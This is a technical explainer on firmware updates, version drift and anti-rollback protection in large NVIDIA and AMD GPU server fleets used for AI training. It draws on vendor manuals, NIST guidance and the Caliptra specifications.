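# Firmware patching, version drift and anti-rollback across large GPU fleets

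## Firmware in a GPU server and why its version matters

Firmware is software stored on a device that starts and controls the device's hardware. It sits below the operating system, in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, defines firmware by the low-level control it provides. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a NIST draft, puts the number of small processors with their own firmware in one system at "tens or hundreds", and counts graphics processors and network controllers among the highly privileged ones.

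Companies use GPU servers by the thousand to train large AI models. Operators install new firmware on them to close security holes, fix faults and support new hardware. In a large fleet, firmware can differ between nodes (single servers in a cluster) that should be identical, a problem called version drift. Old firmware can also come back, which vendors try to prevent with anti-rollback. This refuses firmware older than a set security level, even if its signature is valid.

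### What carries firmware

NVIDIA's DGX H100 is a convenient example because its documentation is public and detailed. It has eight H100 GPUs, two Intel processors, ten drives, ten high-speed network cards and six power supplies (NVIDIA, 2025). Many of these parts sit on two trays, the motherboard tray and the GPU tray (NVIDIA, *About Firmware Updates*).

The most important part of the motherboard tray for updates is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that manages the server even when its main processors are off. Administrators log in to it over the network to read sensors, turn the power on or off and install firmware. If fewer than three of the six power supplies work, the server cannot boot, but the BMC stays available. The system BIOS has the narrower job of starting the main processors and handing control to the operating system.

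The GPU tray has its own manager, the HGX Management Controller (HMC), which works under the server's BMC. Each GPU loads a firmware image called the VBIOS when it starts. A server with eight GPUs therefore has eight copies of the VBIOS, which may not all be the same version.

Both trays also carry external roots of trust (ERoTs), separate chips that check a component's firmware before the component can run it. According to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, the ERoT on an H100 starts first and controls the flash memory that holds the firmware. It authenticates the code for the GPU's security processor, and permanent code inside the GPU then authenticates that code again. A forum answer is weaker evidence than a manual, but the server's inventory is consistent with it, listing one ERoT for every GPU.

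That inventory comes from the BMC. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* (Redfish is a standard interface for managing servers) reports that it has 66 entries, and the sample output in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* names each one. The table groups these entries and adds the devices that the inventory leaves out.

| Where | Component | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
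| Motherboard tray | BMC | 1 | Manages the server |
| | System BIOS | 1 | Starts the main processors |
| | ERoTs | 2 | Check the BMC and BIOS firmware |
| | CPLDs | 2 | Small programmable logic chips for board control |
| | PCIe switches | 2 | Route data between processors, cards and drives |
| | PCIe retimers | 2 | Restore signals that weaken along the board |
| | Power supplies | 6 | Convert incoming power |
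| GPU tray | GPUs (VBIOS) | 8 | Do the arithmetic of training |
| | NVSwitches | 4 | Carry traffic between the GPUs |
| | HMC | 1 | Manages the tray |
| | FPGA | 1 | Reprogrammable logic chip |
| | PCIe switch | 1 | Routes data on the tray |
| | PCIe retimers | 8 | Restore signals |
| | ERoTs | 15 | Check the GPUs, NVSwitches, HMC, FPGA and PCIe switch |
| | InfoROMs | 12 | Store data about each GPU and NVSwitch |
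| Not in the inventory | Drives | 10 | Hold the operating system and cached data |
| | ConnectX-7 network cards | 10 | Link the server to other servers and storage |
| | Intel network devices | 2 | Management traffic |
| | TPM | 1 | Security chip that stores keys |

The last four rows matter because an operator who reads only the BMC's list can believe that a server is current while its network cards run old firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, released in July 2026, includes the drives, Intel network devices and TPM, while NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a separate procedure for the ConnectX-7 cards. Adding these components brings a fully equipped server to 89 items, so a fleet of 1,000 such servers, or 8,000 GPUs, has about 89,000 installed versions to track.

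In NVIDIA's sample list, 18 of the 66 entries have a "No" in the up-to-date column, but only six of those have firmware that differs from the update package: the BMC, the HMC, two ERoTs and two PCIe switches. The other twelve are InfoROMs, which have no image in the package.

Newer servers have a different mix of components. The DGX B300 sample in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* has 70 entries, including twelve power supplies and only seven ERoTs. It also lists ConnectX network devices on the GPU tray. A NIC is a plain network card, while a DPU also has its own processors and operating system, so it needs patching almost like a second server. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* includes a DPU, the BlueField-3.

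The network switches that carry training traffic are also computers with their own firmware. NVIDIA supplies separate update files for the BMC, FPGA, BIOS, CPLDs and ERoTs in the NVLink switches that connect GPUs across each GB200 rack.

### What a signature proves

Vendors sign their firmware images because a device that accepted any firmware would be easy to take over. The vendor computes a signature over the image with a private key that only it holds. The device, or its ERoT, uses the matching public key to check the signature before it installs or runs the image, and the check fails if an attacker has changed even one bit.

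*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) explains that a valid signature establishes who controlled the code at the time of signing and that nobody has modified it since. Both assurances depend on the vendor protecting its private key, because a thief with the key can sign anything. A signature also cannot show that an image is free of flaws, known or unknown, and the paper treats secure development and review as additional requirements.

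A signature check alone does not stop a device from accepting old firmware with known flaws. Suppose a vendor signs an image in 2023, a researcher finds a serious flaw in it in 2025, and the vendor ships a corrected image. The 2023 image's signature still verifies because neither the image nor the key has changed. The device will accept that image unless the vendor revokes the key or the device keeps a record of the oldest version it may accept.

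NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the HMC that could let someone with administrator rights on the BMC gain administrator rights on the HMC. Possible results include code execution. GCVE (2025), another public database, lists the affected versions as HGX-22.10-1-rc57 to rc67. These were official NVIDIA releases, numbered 1.3.0 to 1.5.0. By July 2026 the current version was rc83.

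Administrators install firmware through the BMC, so an attacker who has stolen a patched server's BMC password could try to reinstall rc67, which would reopen the old flaw. By default, NVIDIA's DGX H100 installs system firmware only when it is newer than the existing version. But an administrator can override this by setting a field called ForceUpdate to true, and the firmware guide has a page on forcing a downgrade. Administrators may need to downgrade when a new release turns out to be faulty, or when a replacement part arrives with newer firmware than the rest of the fleet. Because any administrator can override the default, it cannot be the main defence against an attacker with administrator rights. Whether the hardware would block the older image depends on fuses and security version numbers, which work below the level of this setting.

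Old images are also fairly well documented. NVIDIA's *Version 1.0.0* still describes the first DGX H100 release, including package names that are dated March 2023 and end in "prod-signed". The guide lists the current release and nine earlier ones.

### Why one node can hold up a training job

Installing every firmware fix as soon as it comes out is disruptive in a training cluster because of how the jobs work.

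A large model does not fit on one GPU, and one GPU would take far too long to train it. Operators therefore split the model and the training data across thousands of GPUs. In each step, every GPU processes its share, the GPUs exchange results, and all of them update the model together before the next step begins. In the usual synchronous method nobody can start the next step early. If $t_i$ is the time that node $i$ needs for its share, and $c$ is the time for the exchange, then roughly

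$$t_{\text{step}} = \max(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n) + c$$

The slowest node determines how long the computing part of each step takes. If one of 1,000 nodes runs 10% slow, the cluster loses only 0.01% of its computing power, but the computing part of every step takes 10% longer. If each node instead has an independent 0.1% chance of being slow in a given step, the chance that at least one of 1,000 is slow is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

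Slow nodes are common. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on 504 GPUs, describes nodes that operators repeatedly excluded because their speed had degraded. Such nodes may produce no error code, and without speed measurements for each step, the operators noticed them only by comparing whole sessions. The same paper cites a production study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow nodes, with an average delay of 34.59%. *SCOUT* (2026) cites an average slowdown of 1.34 times, which looks like the same result. Both figures cover slow nodes of every cause, so they show how sensitive jobs are to slow nodes but not how often firmware is the cause. According to *Guard* (2026), deviations of even a few percent per node can accumulate at scale.

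A node that stops altogether does more damage. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that in most large systems, one failed GPU or server forces every participant to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. They must also all rebuild their network connections, which alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

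The losses were tolerable at around 32,000 GPUs, where Meta's job spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimated a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery of up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 8 minutes of useful work out of 18, or 44%. They propose dividing the cluster into replicas of thousands of GPUs each and restarting only the one that fails, while the others continue. They report that this raises effective training time to 80%. The extreme sensitivity to single nodes therefore comes from the synchronous method, which most large training systems still use.

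Planned maintenance disrupts a job less than a failure does, because the operator can save a checkpoint and prepare a spare node first. The job still loses the node and has to wait if there is no spare and it isn't designed to tolerate faults.

### Three aims that conflict

In an engineering post about its training clusters, Meta (2024) says it tries to keep firmware current, guarantee capacity with few interruptions, and keep hosts consistent. It reports that hard incompatibilities between hosts are rare outside the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. It wants consistency mostly because it makes debugging easier and serious incidents less likely. When a job across thousands of hosts goes wrong, a mixture of firmware versions is one more possible cause to investigate.

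Fleet operators want to fix known firmware flaws, run the same versions on every node, and keep jobs running. Any two of these aims are fairly easy to combine at the expense of the third. Updating every node at once fixes the flaws quickly and keeps the nodes identical, but stops the jobs. Never updating keeps jobs running on identical nodes, but leaves the flaws in place. Updating a few nodes at a time keeps most of the capacity available, but the fleet runs a mix of old and new firmware until the rollout ends.

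Meta's target for deploying new firmware across its whole fleet is 90 days, compared with 45 days for a new operating system (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki et al., *PIMS*, 2026). NVIDIA has released DGX H100 firmware about every three months since April 2025. An operator who took every release and needed 90 days for each would start the next rollout at about the time the previous one finished, so its servers would almost never all run the same firmware. Skipping releases helps, but someone has to judge which ones are safe to skip. For example, the July 2026 release for the H100 had no fixes for the GPU tray, while the August 2026 release for the B300 included security fixes for it.

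### What kinds of evidence exist

Vendor manuals and standards describe how updates and rollback protection should work. Operators describe what happens in practice, usually from their own point of view, and failure records show what broke in particular clusters. Researchers have tested whether devices accept old signed images, published case reports of failed updates and surveyed unpatched firmware. Much less is published about which firmware versions operators have installed. Meta says it updates more than 50 components but doesn't give their versions. Leonhardi and colleagues believe theirs is the first paper on predictable maintenance at scale, although the system it describes has run for five years. The companies must have data on installed versions. NVIDIA sells software, Mission Control, that compares the firmware on trays and switches with a "Golden Config" file of expected versions.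 Operators have an understandable reason to keep the results private, since an attacker could use a list of installed versions to choose which flaws to try.

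## Updating one server or rack, according to vendor manuals

The most detailed public accounts of firmware updates are the vendors' manuals. They describe how an update should go, but not how often updates fail. NVIDIA's manuals cover both single servers, such as the DGX H100, and full racks of GB200 trays, where more parts depend on one another.

### From download to version check

An administrator first downloads the firmware by hand from NVIDIA's support portal. The July 2026 release for the DGX H100 and H200, version 26.07.2, is a single archive with separate packages for the motherboard tray, the GPU tray, and components such as the drives and TPM. The packages use PLDM, an industry format that combines firmware images for several components in one file, with a header that identifies the devices each image is for. NVIDIA's update tool, nvfwupd, can list the contents of a package and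 compare the firmware versions in it with those on a server.

The server has to be idle but switched on. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* warns that a VBIOS update can be blocked by any GPU activity, including running nvidia-smi, the usual command for checking a GPU's status. A heavy workload during the update can leave a component unusable. Operators therefore have to stop monitoring software as well as running jobs. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article explains that updates to the H100 baseboard can fail when a Dell server is off, because its BMC doesn't list the GPU baseboard in that state.

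On the DGX H100, the administrator then works through these steps:

1. Compare the installed versions with those in the packages.
2. Install the new BMC firmware and reset the BMC.
3. Install the rest of the motherboard tray package.
4. Install the GPU tray package and perform a cold reset.
5. Check the installed versions again.
6. Copy the new BMC and BIOS images into their spare slots.
7. Remove all power from the server for five to six minutes.
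8. Update the network cards, then the TPM and drives.

For the two trays, nvfwupd sends each package to the BMC through its Redfish interface. The BMC creates a numbered task and reports its progress as a percentage. NVIDIA (2025) notes in its guide to the newer DGX B200 that administrators can't update the GPUs' firmware separately and have to install the package for the whole GPU tray.

When the task reaches 100%, the new firmware is on the device but usually isn't running yet. A device with two slots keeps running from its active slot while the new image goes into the inactive one. The next suitable reset starts the device from the new image. For example, a sample status report in NVIDIA's guide to GB200 racks (NVIDIA, 2025) lists a GPU's old and new VBIOS versions, the word "pending", and the kinds of reset that would complete the change.

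After the reset, the spare slot still has the old version. This is useful if the new firmware is faulty, but a device that falls back to its spare slot would run old firmware, possibly with a known flaw. Background copy writes the new image into the spare slot too. For the DGX H100's BMC and BIOS, the administrator starts the copy with the Redfish command CommitImage, after confirming that the new versions are running. Someone who skips this step will see the correct version in the inventory and may not notice that the spare slot is out of date. For the GPU tray, the administrator only has to check that a status field reads "Completed" before the cold reset.

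According to NVIDIA's B200 guide, the BMC can in rare cases report the wrong version for the GPU tray while the server is booting, so administrators should wait for the boot to finish before checking versions. The check also depends on the BMC being trustworthy. Attestation, in which a device signs a report of the firmware it runs, is a stronger check. NVIDIA (2026) supplies reference values for attestation with its GB200 firmware packages.

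### Which components need which reset

NVIDIA divides the DGX H100's components by the kind of reset that activates their new firmware:

| Reset | Effect | Components it activates |
|---|---|---|
| BMC reset | Restarts only the BMC | BMC |
| Cold reset | Turns the server off and on, but leaves standby power | BIOS, PCIe switches, PCIe retimers, GPU tray |
| AC power cycle | Removes all power, including standby power | ERoTs and CPLDs, plus everything above |

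The ERoTs and CPLDs need an AC power cycle, the most disruptive reset, because they keep running on standby power when the rest of the server is off. An AC power cycle activates the new firmware on every component, so an operator who has to do one anyway could in principle skip some of the smaller resets. NVIDIA's steps still include them, partly because the new BMC firmware has to be running before the BMC installs the other firmware.

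On a DGX H100, an AC power cycle may require a visit to the machine. After the administrator turns the chassis off through the BMC, someone has to unplug all six power supplies, wait five to six minutes for the remaining charge to drain, and plug them back in. A power distribution unit (PDU) with remotely switchable outlets avoids this work. GB200 trays support what NVIDIA calls an AUX power cycle, in which a Redfish command cuts standby power without anyone touching a cable.

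### How long it takes

NVIDIA publishes update times for each component. The table compares these times, in minutes and seconds, for the July 2026 release for the DGX H100 and H200 and the August 2026 release for the DGX B300. For components with several units, it gives the total time.

| Component | DGX H100/H200 | DGX B300 |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | 24:44 | 24:12 |
| Motherboard CPLD | 18:15 | 30:26 |
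| Midplane or backplane CPLD | 13:31 | 12:15 |
| Other CPLDs | – | 31:12 |
| Power supplies | 13:51 | Not given |
| BIOS | 8:00 | 8:55 |
| PCIe retimers | 4:04 | – |
| PCIe switches | 1:17 | 1:01 |
| ERoTs | 1:08 | 1:04 |
| **Motherboard tray, in sequence** | **85:00** | **109:05** |
| **Motherboard tray, in parallel** | **68:35** | **34:43** |
| **GPU tray, in parallel** | **11:11** | **10:48** |

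On the H100, the motherboard tray takes much longer to update than the GPU tray. Its BMC and two CPLDs take 56 minutes and 30 seconds, about two thirds of the tray's sequential update time, while the whole GPU tray takes 11 minutes.

Updating components in parallel saves only 16 minutes on the H100 but 74 minutes on the B300. On the B300, the parallel update takes about four minutes longer than the slowest component takes alone. On the H100, it takes almost three times as long as the slowest component, so many of the updates evidently still run one after another.

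These figures are probably too high for servers that are already fairly current. They include almost 32 minutes to update the two H100 CPLDs. The B200 uses the same CPLD versions, which were identical in its April 2025 and July 2026 releases. NVIDIA's tools normally skip components that are up to date, so a server with the previous release may not need its CPLDs updated.

The figures also lack any range, so an operator can't tell how long the slowest server in a fleet would take. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists the same motherboard times as the H100 guide, to the second, which suggests that NVIDIA measured them once and used them for both models.

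In other respects the published times are too low, because they cover only installing firmware on the two trays. *Firmware Update Steps* estimates about 90 minutes for both trays and another 30 minutes for the ConnectX-7 network cards. Restarting the BMC takes a couple of minutes, and removing power takes five or six. The B200's BMC then typically takes up to three minutes to come back, but sometimes about ten. If the H100 behaves similarly, these steps take between 2 hours and 2 hours 24 minutes in total. This total excludes draining the node, booting the operating system, updating the drives and TPM, and testing the server before it goes back to work.

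NVIDIA has issued a newer motherboard package for the H100, dated November 2026, but its instructions still list the October 2025 GPU tray package.

### When the order matters

A fleet operator can't always install the newest firmware directly. On the DGX B200, for example, updating the VBIOS from a version before 97.00.5E to one after 97.00.7C might fail because NVIDIA changed the firmware's data structures. The BMC then reports that it could not verify the image, so an administrator could easily think the download was corrupted.

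The solution is to install a version between those two first. In NVIDIA's 2025 guide, administrators install a "transition" package on the GPU tray, perform a cold reset, install the latest package, and restart the server again. Because the tray can only be updated as a whole, every component on it is updated twice. If each update takes about 11 minutes, the extra step adds that much time plus another reset. The July 2026 release still includes the transition package, which dates from January 2025, so a server that has been in storage could need it long after the rest of the fleet has been updated.

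The H100 had a similar constraint. Administrators moving from release 1.0.0 or 1.1.1 to 24.09.1 had to install 1.1.3 first. If they skipped it, they had to reset the BMC to its factory settings.

#### Network firmware that a reboot does not load

ConnectX-7 network cards need an AC power cycle after an update to firmware versions 28.36.1010 and later. A reboot doesn't load the new firmware properly, even though NVIDIA's tool prints an instruction to reset the card or reboot the server. NVIDIA described this problem in its B200 guide in May 2025, and its *Known Issues* page for the H100 and H200 still lists it.

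An operator who follows the message can end up with new firmware stored on the card and old firmware running. NVIDIA's steps make this more likely because they put the server's AC power cycle before the network card update, so someone who follows them in order has to cut the power a second time. NVIDIA's *Updating ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 Firmware* does put an AC power cycle after the card update.

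The tool can also report errors after a successful update. It tries to query an internal bridge device that it cannot update, and NVIDIA says this query is expected to fail. In NVIDIA's sample, the output ends with a message about "one or more errors" even though all eight network devices updated correctly. A script for thousands of servers would have to ignore this error without ignoring real ones, and check the running version after the power cycle.

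#### The change from the 2011 to the 2023 certificate

Sometimes one component's firmware has to change before another's will work. Secure Boot makes the BIOS check the signatures of software it loads while starting the server, including the expansion ROM, a small driver stored on a network card. The BIOS accepts the driver if its signature leads back to a certificate in the BIOS's trust store. For many years that was a Microsoft certificate from 2011, which is close to expiring.

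NVIDIA (2025) announced in its October 2025 release notes for the ConnectX-7 that this version was the last signed with the 2011 certificate and that releases from February 2026 on would use only the 2023 one. It announced the same switch for the BlueField-3 DPU on its *Customer Affecting Changes* page and told customers to update their trust stores before June 27, 2026. In the February 2026 ConnectX-7 notes, NVIDIA (2026) lists the new certificate as a requirement for Secure Boot. NVIDIA (2026) identifies it in the notes for the older ConnectX-4 as a Microsoft certificate for option ROMs, also called expansion ROMs.

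The safe order is therefore to update the trust store before the network card. Updating the card first may prevent its driver from loading during boot. A server that boots over the network through that card might then fail to start, even though the card and its firmware are fine.

The July 2026 BIOS updates for the H100 and B200 add Microsoft's 2023 key exchange key (KEK), which authorises changes to the list of trusted certificates. A network card's driver is verified by a separate option ROM certificate. An operator should check the trust store for that certificate, because the update may not have added it, though earlier BIOS versions may already have included it.

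NVIDIA switched more abruptly than Microsoft recommended. A reader's comment on a Microsoft blog post quotes Microsoft's advice to keep supplying software signed with the 2011 certificate alongside the new version until most devices have updated their trust stores. Supplying both would have given operators more time to update their servers and network cards in either order.

#### Other dependencies

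A DPU's firmware also has to match the software on the DPU's own processor. For example, BlueField-3 firmware release 32.38.1002 doesn't work with older BlueField software. For a card in NIC mode, where it acts as a plain network card, the upgrade involves switching it to DPU mode, power cycling the host, installing the new software, switching the card back to NIC mode and power cycling the host again.

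Drives can have similar requirements. From BMC release 26.11.10, the DGX H100 can update Micron 7450 drives through the BMC, but only if they already run firmware E2MU300. The July 2026 release still listed E2MU200 for these drives. An administrator has to update a drive with E2MU200 once from the server's operating system before the BMC can update it.

### Updating a GB200 rack

A GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs so closely that they can work almost like one large server. It has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, nine NVLink switch trays, and power shelves that supply the whole rack. NVIDIA's cluster software, Base Command Manager, can update many trays with one command. The software can also do a dry run, which lists the components an update would change and those it would skip.

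| Part of the rack | Order of updates | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | BMC package, then HMC package | AUX power cycle after each |
| NICs and DPUs in the compute tray | Each device separately | Reset the NIC and reboot the host |
| NVLink switch tray | BMC, FPGA and ERoT; then CPLDs; then BIOS and its ERoT; then the switch's operating system | AUX power cycles, and a reboot for the operating system |
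| Power shelf | Controller's backup slot, then its primary slot; power supplies separately | Immediate, or at the next reset |

According to NVIDIA, each compute tray needs repeated power cycles because the BMC has too little memory to hold a second firmware package after the first. Removing power clears the memory and activates the new BMC firmware. The administrator can then install the HMC package, which includes the firmware for the GPUs and the main processors. The tray's operating system has to be running when the GPU firmware is installed, so the administrator can't leave the tray off between the two packages. In one example the BMC package took 13 minutes, and the BMC needs another two to three minutes to respond after each power cycle.

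At two power cycles per tray, the 18 compute trays need 36 power cycles. Many of these can run at the same time, so the total matters more because something can go wrong in each cycle than because of the time it adds to the maintenance.

NVIDIA's instructions for the switch trays are less consistent. The general steps in the rack guide call for a power cycle after each component, but a later note allows the CPLD and BIOS to be updated without one in between. NVIDIA's *Upgrading System Firmware*, part of the manual for the switches' operating system, recommends installing everything and then power cycling once. Updating the firmware on nine switches therefore takes 27, 18 or 9 power cycles, respectively, not counting any reboot for the operating system.

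The switch manual also gives estimated update times: 12 minutes for the BMC, 10 for the CPLDs, 10 for the operating system, 4 for the BIOS, 2 for the FPGA and 15 seconds for each ERoT. Updating all of these on one switch therefore takes about 38 and a half minutes, excluding the power cycle, though not every release changes every component.

NVIDIA warns in its 2026 release notes that NVLink traffic can fail after only some of a rack's switch trays reboot, so updating one tray at a time can disrupt a working rack. Operators should either restart all the trays, or restart the software that controls the NVLink network once every tray is back. If certain jobs are running during a partial reboot, later GPU resets may fail and the rack may need a power cycle. It is therefore more practical to schedule switch maintenance for the whole rack, with all 72 GPUs, than for individual trays.

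NVIDIA also documents an automated workflow for the switches in *NVLink Switch Firmware Upgrade*. The workflow stops if a switch's configuration has drifted from the intended one. After the upgrade, it compares the actual firmware with the expected versions and reboots the switch if the new firmware is installed but not active. If the versions still don't match, the workflow fails and someone has to investigate.

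Power shelves have their own controllers and power supplies, each with its own firmware. The administrator writes the controller's backup slot first and then the primary slot, so no background copy is necessary. The rack can contain either of two Delta shelf designs with slightly different procedures, and the administrator has to look up the part number to choose the right procedure. Updating a power supply turns it off temporarily. NVIDIA recommends that the rack be idle during the update, even though no GPU firmware is changing.

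Each compute tray in the guide's examples also has four ConnectX-7 cards and two BlueField-3 DPUs. The administrator updates these from the tray's operating system, not through the BMC, and NVIDIA provides a script to do this across all nodes. An operator with several kinds of server can't use one rule for all network cards. To activate new ConnectX-7 firmware on these trays, the administrator resets the card and reboots the host, which differs from the procedure for the DGX H100. For the newer GB300, Lenovo's *Compute tray firmware* manual requires updating each of four ConnectX-8 ports individually, then performing an AC power cycle.

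The newest NVIDIA guide covers the GB200 and GB300 together. NVIDIA's *Overview* keeps the same order of updates and the same AUX power cycles, so the repeated power cycles are not limited to the first GB200 releases. The main differences are the firmware files, the ConnectX-8 cards in the GB300, and a fourth CPLD found only in the GB200's switches.

### Firmware recipes

Because there are so many dependencies, vendors test particular combinations of versions and publish them as firmware recipes. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* says the latest recipe "must be followed" on all devices for the installation to succeed.

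NVIDIA's recipe 1.3.6 for the GB200, released in March 2026, includes firmware for the compute trays, switches, network cards and power shelves, as well as the operating system and GPU driver. For the ConnectX-7 network card, it specifies firmware 28.47.2526, although NVIDIA had released the newer 28.48.1000 in February. An operator who installs each component's newest firmware as soon as it is released will therefore drift from the tested combination.

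A recipe can specify different versions for the same kind of part. Recipe 1.3.6 lists one ERoT version for compute trays and an older one for switch trays. It also lists two VBIOS versions for two GPU variants. A program that checks for version drift therefore has to identify the hardware before it can determine whether a difference is a mistake.

NVIDIA published six general releases for the GB200 between June 2025 and March 2026. The 1.3.6 notes list only one tested upgrade path, from 1.3.2, released in January. Operators on older versions may have to install 1.3.2 first or accept an untested jump, which makes skipping releases less attractive. Version 1.3.6 also fixes a VBIOS fault that could make the GPU driver hang after about 60 days or more of uptime.

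The recipe can also be wrong. The DGX H100's 24.09.1 release specified ConnectX-7 firmware 28.39.3560. NVIDIA's *Fixed Known Issues* later recommended 28.42.1000 because GPUs could disappear from the system after a long run and network ports could stay down after a reboot. Operators who had followed the original recipe then had to update the cards again.

### AMD's approach

For its older MI200 accelerators, AMD (2025) provides an update tool that administrators run on the server's own operating system. They need root access, which gives them full control of that system, and have to close all applications and make sure no operating system updates are pending in the background before they start. NVIDIA's usual route through the BMC depends less on the operating system, although GB200 GPU updates still require it to be running.

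The route affects who might be able to attempt an update. An attacker who takes over the server's operating system would already have the access that AMD's tool requires, but to use NVIDIA's usual route they would also need the BMC's credentials or another way to reach the BMC.

AMD's instructions also apply to servers in which an accelerator is being replaced. Repairs are therefore an occasion to check firmware as well.

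### Updates without a server restart

A few components can take new firmware without restarting the whole server or switch. The clearest example is transceivers, the modules that connect network cables to a switch. NVIDIA's switch software resets only the transceiver during the update, which presumably interrupts its link briefly.

The BMC is another partial exception, because activating its firmware requires resetting only the BMC, not the main processors or GPUs. NVIDIA still tells administrators to stop user jobs before the update, so its instructions don't support updating the BMC during training. The controller in a power shelf can also activate its firmware immediately.

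None of these options covers the firmware closest to the training job. On the DGX H100, updating the BIOS or anything on the GPU tray requires at least a cold reset. In the GB200 rack, the firmware for the NVSwitch chips comes with the switch's operating system, and updating that requires a reboot. The HMC flaw described earlier is in the GPU tray's firmware, so an operator has to take the server out of service to fix it.

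## How rollback protection works, according to standards and manuals

Because a signature check alone would accept old, flawed firmware, anti-rollback adds a second check. Each image contains a security version number (SVN), and the device stores the lowest SVN it will accept. An image may run only if it passes both checks:

$$\text{signature valid} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{SVN}_{\text{image}} \ge \text{SVN}_{\text{min}}$$

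The SVN is inside the signed part of the image, so an attacker can't raise it without invalidating the signature.

### Security versions and release numbers

Vendors give every release a new number, but they raise the SVN only when devices must refuse older images. Because many releases can share an SVN and the device treats them alike, most downgrades stay possible until the minimum rises. For example, NVIDIA's manual for the BMC in GB200 switch trays shows a sample minimum of 1, although its change history refers to several firmware versions.

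A device can run a firmware image with a higher security version number (SVN) without raising the minimum SVN it accepts. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* defines the image's SVN and the device's minimum separately. In its example, a device runs an image with SVN 10 but has a minimum of 7, so it would still accept images with SVNs 7 to 9. The specification is part of Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside data-centre chips such as processors, GPUs and network cards.

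NVIDIA's release tables make it hard to predict which downgrades will work. The DGX B200 guide lists each component's firmware version but not its SVN. Similarly, the release numbers of the firmware with the HMC flaw described earlier and of the current firmware don't establish that the minimum SVN rose between the two.

### What the standards require

Regenscheid's NIST guidelines, finalized in May 2018, say that an update mechanism must be "capable of preventing unauthorized updates" to an earlier authentic version with a security weakness. They allow rollback, but say that a device that supports it should have controls that stop an attacker from using it. One suggested control is to require a person at the machine, which would be slow in a fleet of thousands. The guidelines let the manufacturer choose whether to use fuses, counters or other storage.

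The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, requires server components to have a way to revoke firmware the vendor has already signed.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* requires a chip to refuse to boot Caliptra firmware whose security version number (SVN) is below the counter in its fuses, even if the signature is valid. Each separately signed boot stage needs its own counter, which must be able to reach at least 64, and vendors should use it "sparingly".

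Caliptra also has a fuse that turns anti-rollback off, and its documents give conflicting guidance on when to use it. The main specification lets a platform vendor set the fuse if another chip handles rollback protection. The SVN specification says that nobody should ever set it on a production device. A buyer can't assume that a chip with Caliptra has the protection on, although the chip's signed measurements include the fuse's state. Because Caliptra is a specification, it doesn't establish how any GPU now in service behaves.

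### Where a device stores its minimum

#### Fuses

A fuse starts at 0, and burning it permanently changes it to 1. Fuse counters usually use thermometer code, in which each increase burns one more fuse. In a field of eight fuses, 3 is 00000111 and 4 is 00001111. A field of $N$ fuses therefore allows $N$ increases.

Ordinary binary numbers don't work well for a version counter stored in fuses, because a burned fuse can't be changed back to 0. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would require resetting two fuses, so the next value the device could reach from 3 is 7 (111). NVIDIA notes in a manual for its DRIVE software that a binary field of $N$ fuses can hold any value from 0 to $2^N - 1$. But each increase has to burn at least one unused fuse, so the field never allows more than $N$ increases. It is best suited to a value that the manufacturer writes once.

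NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, which covers its DRIVE computers for vehicles, describes both methods. NVIDIA burns a 7-bit binary value on its production line, and software can't change that value afterwards. The company that builds the vehicle's system can later raise a separate 32-bit thermometer value. The device adds the two values to get the minimum for NVIDIA's early boot firmware, so the highest possible minimum is 127 + 32 = 159.

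The manuals for DRIVE and Jetson, NVIDIA's embedded computers for robots and similar devices, explain the fuse coding in more detail than the company's data-centre manuals do, but an H100 or a GB200 tray may work differently.

Fuses can run out. CHIPS Alliance's sample configuration gives each component only eight steps, while Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a field of 255 fuses. A vendor that raised the minimum version every three months would use up eight steps in two years and 64 steps in 16 years. Once no steps are left, the device keeps enforcing the highest minimum but can't block any release later found to be flawed.

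Fuses can also fail. CHIPS Alliance recommends using three fuses for each step and counting the step as complete if any of the three reads 1. This works because a fuse is far more likely to stay stuck at 0 than to change to 1 by itself. If the power fails partway through, the fuses already burned stay burned, and the device burns the rest at the next boot.

DRIVE computers burn fuses only when the voltages and temperature are suitable. Otherwise they continue booting and try again at the next boot. An update can therefore succeed without raising the minimum firmware version, and two machines with identical firmware can have different minimums.

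#### A signed file of minimums

According to NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, the Jetson processor doesn't have enough fuses to give every component its own counter, so a signed file lists the minimum allowed versions for most components. A 128-fuse counter protects the version of that file. Raising the minimum for any component on the list requires a new version of the file, so all the listed components share the counter's 128 steps.

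In NVIDIA's example, someone installs version 3 of the boot firmware and then tries to go back to version 1. Version 1 installs successfully, but the device stops at the next boot because it requires at least version 3. The example puts version 1 in both slots, so the device has no newer image to boot instead.

Caliptra's specification avoids this by also checking SVNs during the update, before the device applies the new image, so a fleet operator gets an error message instead of a server that won't start.

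#### Counters in protected memory

A monotonic counter can also be an ordinary number in rewritable memory, with protected code that only increases it. A 32-bit counter of this kind can reach about 4.3 billion, far higher than fuses can count.

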